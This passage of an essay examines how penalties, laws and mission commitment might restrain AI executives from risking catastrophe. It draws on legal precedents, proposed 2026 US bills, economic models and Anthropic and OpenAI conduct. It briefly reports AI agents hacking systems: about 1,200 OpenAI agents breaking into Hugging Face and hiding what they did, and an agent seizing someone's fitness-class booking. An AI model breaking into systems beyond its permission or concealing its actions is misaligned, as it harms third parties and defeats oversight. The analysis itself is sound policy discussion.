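This makes the penalty a very poor price. A price would stop the releases whose expected harm exceeds their benefit and allow the others. The penalty would reproduce society's threshold of 0.012% only if the chance of conviction were about 9.98%, and nobody could tune a justice system that finely. At any higher chance, the penalty works as a ban, and someone other than the executive has to decide which releases it covers.

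The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in 1984 that lawmakers should set prices when they can measure harm accurately, and impose sanctions when they can more easily say how people should behave. Extinction risk is extremely hard to measure, but officials could identify some conduct that is plainly too dangerous, such as training a very powerful model without basic protection against theft. An essay in Lawfare likewise treats lawsuits as a useful but secondary way to govern frontier AI, and prefers administrative regulation if forced to choose.

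Punishing the act also deters people who don't believe in the danger. An overconfident executive who puts the risk of disaster at one in a million will hardly fear a penalty that depends on the disaster happening, but will still fear a law against releasing a model without a permit, because the law applies however the release turns out.

A criminal law also binds competitors in the same country. An executive who valued survival at $1 trillion would accept up to a 10.4% risk of extinction if a rival would otherwise take a 10% risk. If the law cut the rival's risk to 1%, the executive would accept only about 1.5%, even without fearing prison.

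Enforcement is harder than the table suggests. Inspectors can see whether a company has published a model, but they may not know about a training run inside its data centre. If a government finds out only after the model has escaped, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

### Britain's crime of wrecking a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended a new crime of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. Parliament created a version of it in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which took effect in March 2016. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for making a decision that causes the bank to fail, or for not trying to prevent such a decision.

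Prosecutors have to prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, that the manager's conduct fell far below what is reasonable to expect of someone in that job, and that the decision did cause the failure. The crisis would have given prosecutors many cases to consider, but the law does not apply to decisions made before it took effect. No prosecution under it has become public in more than ten years.

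That record does not show whether the offence deters anyone. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the best-known case, the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023 because its American parent had collapsed. Bankers might be behaving better because of the law, or they might have concluded that prosecutors will never use it.

An AI version of the law would punish only harm that had already happened. It would also excuse an executive who honestly did not see the danger, however foolish it was to miss it. Proving the cause could be harder than at a bank, because a criminal who built a pathogen might have used several companies' models.

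Prosecutors have sent bank chiefs to prison for other crimes. In 2015, Iceland's Supreme Court upheld a sentence of five and a half years for the former chief executive of Kaupthing, a bank that collapsed in 2008. The case concerned a share purchase that the bank had secretly financed to make itself look stronger. Courts are used to judging such deception, which is much easier to prove than an unreasonable appetite for risk.

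### Rats in a warehouse

American law has a stricter rule for food and drugs, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Executives can be guilty of a crime if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to show that the executive took part in the violation or intended it.

The leading case involved John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses, warned the company, and later found signs of rats again. Park had delegated the cleaning, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. The law forbids keeping food in conditions where it might become contaminated, so a conviction does not require anyone to have fallen ill. An executive has a defence if preventing the violation was impossible.

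The doctrine shows that a legislature can punish the head of a large company for a dangerous condition before it does any harm. But the penalties have usually been light. The court fined Park $250. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison after their company's eggs caused a national salmonella outbreak in 2010. The maximum for a first offence without intent is one year.

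Light penalties can still deter if conviction is likely. But a 10% chance of one year in prison would do little to offset a $5 billion gain. If each year counts as $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the $50 billion assumed for 20 years, the expected sanction is only $250 million. The doctrine also requires that the company has broken a rule. Food inspectors have long known how to recognize a dirty warehouse, but the rules for a safe AI training run are still developing.

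### The proposals in Congress

Existing American law may not cover executives whose AI agents break into other people's computers. The main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for people who mean to break in. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that prosecutors would struggle to apply current law to hacking without human intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found no clear answer under existing rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House nevertheless wants lawsuits rather than new regulation to keep AI safe.

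Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, disagreed with the White House and much of his party. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026).

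*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bill's terms. People who operate an AI agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives could go to prison, but the reported provisions refer only to operators and developers, so prosecutors might have to show that an executive was one or the other.

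Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that the bill's supporters argue liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Such liability might well have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which according to 葉 involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that also tried to hide what they had done. Punishing near misses like that one could restrain executives while courts still exist. But it would do little about a model that misbehaves only once nobody can stop it, or one that helps a terrorist without hacking anything.

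Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a much broader bill on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Anyone who tried to violate or get around these prohibitions could receive up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty".

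This bill punishes illegal development even if it harms no one. Sanders and Casar compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill covers any person, so it could in principle apply to an engineer as well as a chief executive. Of the proposals in Congress, it comes closest to the last column of the table. It depends heavily on the new agency to detect illegal development.

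A third proposal would regulate companies, with no prison terms reported. Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating it with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe release, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

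A power to block a release could prevent an extinction without anyone having to calculate how much an executive fears prison. The executive would still need a reason to obey, but violating a government order is much easier to prove than recklessness. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including a state's version of the Future of Life Institute's bill.

The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The Hawley–Murphy and Sanders–Casar bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

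### Vague crimes

Executives can obey a criminal law only if they can tell what it forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The leading models arguably qualify. If so, the law would make nearly everyone in the industry a criminal and leave prosecutors to choose whom to charge.

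The Hawley–Murphy bill has a similar weakness. Almost any good coding agent can hack, so a developer would nearly always know that its agent could, and the case would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. In Australia, an AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software for a full fitness class and gave its user another person's place, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Sending an executive to prison over that would be absurd, but the same failure of safeguards in a hospital could kill people.

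Supporters can reply that courts already decide what is reasonable in medicine and engineering. That works when there are enough cases to learn from, which may well happen with agents that hack. For catastrophes, a regulator could publish specific requirements in advance and promise that executives who met them would not be prosecuted. The rules would be clear, but they would also protect an executive who followed them while knowing about a danger the rules had missed.

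### Hiding incidents and leaving the job

Severe punishment, like a harsh public reaction, can tempt executives to hide dangerous incidents. Ohm told the senators that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile group exploits them.

Lawmakers could weaken the temptation by requiring reports and offering leniency to people who make them promptly. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could likewise forgive honest mistakes and still punish executives who knowingly skipped a required precaution. Rewards for whistleblowers would also make secrets harder to keep.

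Personal liability might also drive away the people best suited to run an AI company. Suppose a cautious candidate thinks the job carries a 10% chance of a disaster, and an overconfident one thinks the chance is 1%. Both expect a disaster to lead to their conviction half the time, and both regard prison as equivalent to losing $50 billion. The expected loss from prison is then $2.5 billion for the cautious candidate and $250 million for the overconfident one. If the job is otherwise worth $1 billion to each, only the overconfident candidate will take it.

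The danger is greatest under laws that punish harm regardless of fault, because good management offers only partial protection from them. A law against specific dangerous acts treats the two candidates more fairly, since either can stay out of prison by obeying it. It is also somewhat reassuring that New England men whose wives' property was at risk still went into banking, and ran safer banks than colleagues with more protection. But none of them faced 20 years in prison for an honest mistake, and bankers in 1870 could not easily move their business to another country.

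AI developers might be able to train their models abroad instead of in the United States. A strict American law would restrain executives much less if they could, or if foreign rivals took over the work. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere.

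## Whether commitment to a mission restrains executives

Many people would refuse to gamble with everyone's life even if they faced no financial, legal or reputational penalty for it. A simpler objection to the argument about pay is therefore that people who care about humanity do not need to be paid to avoid destroying it. If AI executives care about humanity in this way, it may hardly matter that their pay cannot price extinction.

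### How little concern it takes

The executive in the running example gains $5 billion from a successful release, loses $25 billion in a disaster and accepts a risk of up to 16.7%. So far this executive has ignored everyone else. Suppose instead that the executive gives other people's gains and losses a weight w, where w = 1 means caring about a stranger's dollar as much as one's own. If the release is worth B to the world and a disaster costs the world H, the threshold becomes

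(G + wB) / (G + wB + K + wH)

Suppose w is one-thousandth. If a life is worth $1 million, this executive would pay $1,000 to save a stranger, which is decent but not exceptional. The world's $1 trillion gain then counts as $1 billion, and the $8,200 trillion loss from extinction counts as $8.2 trillion. The threshold falls to about 0.07%, which is still six times society's 0.012%. But to make a selfish executive as careful as this one, a board would need a penalty of $6.9 trillion, far more than the $25 billion the executive owns.

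| Weight on other people | Highest acceptable risk of a $10tn pandemic | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| One-millionth | 16.7% | 13.1% |
| One ten-thousandth | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| One-thousandth | 14.6% | 0.07% |
| One-hundredth | 10.7% | 0.02% |
| Equal to oneself | 9.1% | 0.012% |

Slight concern for others deters an executive from risking extinction far more than any feasible penalty would, but it adds little deterrence against risking the pandemic. If the executive gives others' losses a thousandth of the weight of their own, the pandemic's $10 trillion in harm counts as only $10 billion, less than the executive already stands to lose.

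The calculation depends on concern growing in proportion to the number of victims, and for most people it probably doesn't. Someone who would pay $1,000 to save one stranger does not feel 8.2 billion times as strongly about 8.2 billion strangers. If saving everyone else were worth $200 billion to the executive, eight times their wealth, the threshold would be about 2.2%, which is much lower than 16.7% but still about 180 times too high.

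### People who work for a cause

Economists have a theory of workers who care about the result of their work as well as the pay. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries. Effort e is the chance that the project succeeds, and it costs the worker e²/2. The worker receives a bonus b for success and also values the success itself at θ (theta), so the best choice of effort is

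e = b + θ

A worker who values success at a dollar for its own sake will work as hard for it as for a one-dollar bonus. If success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, apart from any bonus, and the worker has no good offers elsewhere, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if θ is at least π.

Suppose success is worth $400,000 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a $200,000 bonus for success and succeeds 20% of the time. A worker who personally values success at $200,000 gets a $100,000 bonus and succeeds 30% of the time. One who values it at $400,000 gets no bonus and succeeds 40% of the time. The theory fits evidence that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

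By this account, a board should put more effort into choosing an executive who shares the mission than into designing the bonus. Anthropic tries something similar with its staff, reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted they would not be happy. But some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, so a good answer may only reflect preparation.

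Competition also limits how far commitment can replace money. When workers have good offers elsewhere, the employer in the model has to match those offers, minus a discount for the workers' commitment. The model assumes that bonuses leave commitment unchanged.

A more serious problem is that commitment makes people work harder at whatever their mission is, and an AI executive's mission may give them reason to hurry. Anthropic's chief executive recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If the executive in the running example thinks a release is worth $100 trillion to the world instead of $1 trillion, the extinction risk they would accept at a weight of one-thousandth rises from 0.07% to about 1.3%.

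### Fines at the day-care centre

If executives already have a conscience, putting a price on catastrophe might weaken it. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent came late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pickups for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for coming at least ten minutes late, and they dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The other four centres never charged a fine.

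In the six centres with the fine, late pickups rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16, then to almost 19 in the four weeks after the fine ended. In the other centres they fell from 10 to about 8. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment and again found that lateness rose and did not fall when the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

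A popular explanation is that the fine turned an imposition on the teacher into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offered another. The contract did not cover lateness, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the fine, they learned that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they still knew this after it ended. The researchers did not think every fine would work this way, and a very large one might well have stopped the lateness.

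Later evidence is mixed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less if they were fined, and the fine did not change their moral view of lateness. These predictions are weaker evidence than the Haifa parents' actual behavior. But lateness also fell in a French city that fined late parents, the opposite of what happened in Haifa. The city had told parents how lateness affected the staff, charged more for longer delays and kept the power to exclude children.

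Even a large penalty could do harm if it displaced enough of an executive's concern for other people. Suppose a new clause doubles the executive's possible loss to $50 billion, but the executive comes to see catastrophe as a business risk with a price and gives other people a weight of one ten-thousandth instead of one-thousandth. The highest extinction risk the executive would accept then rises about eightfold, from 0.07% to about 0.6%.

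Nobody has tested whether penalties weaken executives' sense of obligation in this way, and the comparison with day care is weak for extinction. A clawback clause would not make any executive see extinction as mainly a loss of stock. The danger is more realistic for harms that money can compensate. A manager who loses 5% of a bonus for each data leak may conclude that leaks are acceptable at that price. Token penalties are the riskiest, because a charge equal to the full expected harm would restrain even an executive with no conscience.

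### Good intentions and a bad estimate

Concern for others lowers the risk an executive is willing to take, but the executive still has to estimate the risk correctly. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing extinction, but an altruistic executive believes the chance is 0.05%. If they are willing to accept a risk of up to 0.07%, they will go ahead with it, just as a selfish executive would.

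An altruistic executive needs a much more accurate estimate of the risk than a selfish one does. A selfish executive with a threshold of 16.7% makes the same decision whether the risk is 0.05% or 1%, but that difference changes the altruist's decision. An executive who has spent years building a model has strong motives to believe the lower figure.

People who share an aim can disagree about the risk. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". The AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and so probably an agreement with China. If the group is right, a sincere executive who follows Amodei's plan could still take an enormous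 risk.

### How a sincere altruist can race

An accurate estimate isn't enough either if the executive believes that a less careful rival would go ahead anyway. Suppose the executive who gives other people a weight of one-thousandth thinks that if the company holds back, a rival will release a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Holding back then also carries a 10% risk, so the highest risk the executive would accept from the company's own model rises from 0.07% to about 10.1%. For an executive who cares about every stranger as much as themselves, it is almost exactly 10%.

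Even a perfect altruist will therefore release a model with an 8% chance of causing extinction if doing so prevents the rival from releasing one with a 10% chance. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 2 percentage points saves an expected 164 million lives.

Two altruistic chief executives can still end up racing each other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 1% if both companies spent two more years on safety. Each executive thinks that releasing a model now would carry a risk of 8% if their own company did it and 12% if the other did. Both would prefer that both companies wait, but each expects the other to go ahead, so each hurries to release first. The world then faces a risk of 8% or more instead of 1%.

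A reader made a similar argument about Anthropic in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company does, then stopping unilaterally is a bad bet. These odds are illustrative, but they show that the reasoning can be used to justify a 20% risk of extinction, which is about 1,600 times society's threshold.

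The argument depends on the safer release replacing the rival's. If the rival releases its model as well, the world faces both risks, and an 8% risk and a separate 10% risk combine to about 17%, which is worse than the 10% from holding back. If the company's example makes the rival more careful and cuts the rival's risk from 10% to 8%, releasing the company's own model reduces the total risk only if that model's risk is below about 2.2%.

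Amodei expects Anthropic to influence its rivals and calls this a "race to the top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing at the front pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei admits that the approach also works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. This seriously weakens the case for racing at the front, because Anthropic could get some of the benefit without leading. But nobody has measured either effect, so an altruist could honestly support or oppose racing at the front.

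The obvious solution is an agreement that slows every company. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. They said that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but he wanted companies and governments to set limits on speed jointly.

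Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. An altruist who feared reckless rivals would probably make the same proposal, but so might a selfish executive who wanted to protect their company's lead.

### Altman's equity and OpenAI's postponed listing

Statements alone are not enough to distinguish a sincere altruist from a selfish executive. Conduct is better evidence, but only when the executive gives up something a selfish person would keep.

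Sam Altman runs OpenAI without owning any of it directly. In an interview described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), he mentioned only a "tiny, tiny sliver" of exposure through an old investment. He now regrets not taking stock, partly because people trusted him less without it. Asked whether his real motive was power, he said that "would be closer to true", and also spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and of wanting to leave a mark.

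Altman's lack of OpenAI equity is good evidence that a rising share price does not motivate him. It is much weaker evidence that he is concerned for humanity, because someone who wants a place in history also has a reason to develop advanced AI first. He also has no OpenAI stock to lose in a disaster.

In September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He later said the mission would come first even if the shares eventually fell a lot. Waiting could be costly for OpenAI, which gives up a chance to raise money, and for employees who would like to sell stock, but Altman personally loses very little. The company may also have wanted to avoid investors' questions so soon after its models broke into Hugging Face. Postponing a share sale does not by itself slow the training or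 release of any model.

### The 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledges at about $79 billion in October, using the last private share price. At the 24 November price, they were worth more than $100 billion. According to the company's filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable.

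Giving money away does not make a selfish founder more careful, because it shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. But it does make a founder who cares about others more careful. If the founder gives others' welfare a weight of one-thousandth, keeping only a fifth of the stake lowers the extinction risk they would accept from 0.07% to about 0.02%, because they have less to gain personally. The effect disappears if the founder enjoys giving the money away as much as keeping it.

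The founders can also give away their wealth and keep their voting power. According to Sataua, each founder keeps a say over the founders' 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters as long as they keep at least 2% of the shares they owned at the public offering. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic spent $2.75m guarding Dario Amodei, four times his salary* that Amodei can even vote shares that other people give to two charity funds.

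The founders' pledge is revocable, so it costs them nothing until they hand over the shares. If they do, it will be strong evidence that they are generous, but not that they are cautious. Amodei presented the pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, and someone who cares deeply about inequality can still misjudge the chance of extinction.

### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment,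 according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Both assessments could be right, because a delay can hurt a company and still do little to make the world safer. This one may therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of improved safety.

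Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. If Anthropic kept this wait in place while AI took over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. One would expect this difference from someone who accepts the argument about rivals and will wait much longer if everyone else has to.

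It is hard to tell how much the delay cost the founders. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The rise made each founder about $1.7 billion richer, but the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before and might have recovered anyway. But in September, AI-related shares fell worldwide after industry leaders called for slower development, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Investors may mind a short delay at one company less than a slowdown across the industry.

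Outsiders also can't easily check what Anthropic gave up. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying, though its decision to move more than 100 skilled people is harder to explain that way.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

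Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon told Mills that this was two months before any of the Anthropic stock would have vested, which requires six months of employment. Other researchers had resigned from AI companies over safety, but they had worked there for years and presumably kept their stock.

This is probably the clearest evidence of sincerity from 2026, because Coxon gave up something valuable and could not get it back. The evidence is imperfect, since Coxon still owns stock in OpenAI, a former employer, and the resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Coxon also had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that pressure to race might lead the company to do so in the future.

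Coxon described "excessive paranoia" inside the industry about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. If that is right, AI executives may overestimate the danger from rivals as well as underestimate the danger they pose themselves. In the running example, the altruist who thinks the rival's risk is 10% accepts a risk of up to 10.1%. If the rival's true risk is 2%, the altruist should accept only about 2.1%.

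Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. But Hubinger had not resigned. Staying is not evidence of indifference, because two people who share the same fear can choose differently depending on whether they think they can do more good inside the company.

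Coxon was a researcher, not an executive, and leaving gave Coxon no power over what Anthropic builds. Resignations like this can also weaken the restraint that a shared mission is supposed to provide. If the most worried people leave, the company's future leaders will come from those who think the risk is lower or who find the argument about rivals more convincing.
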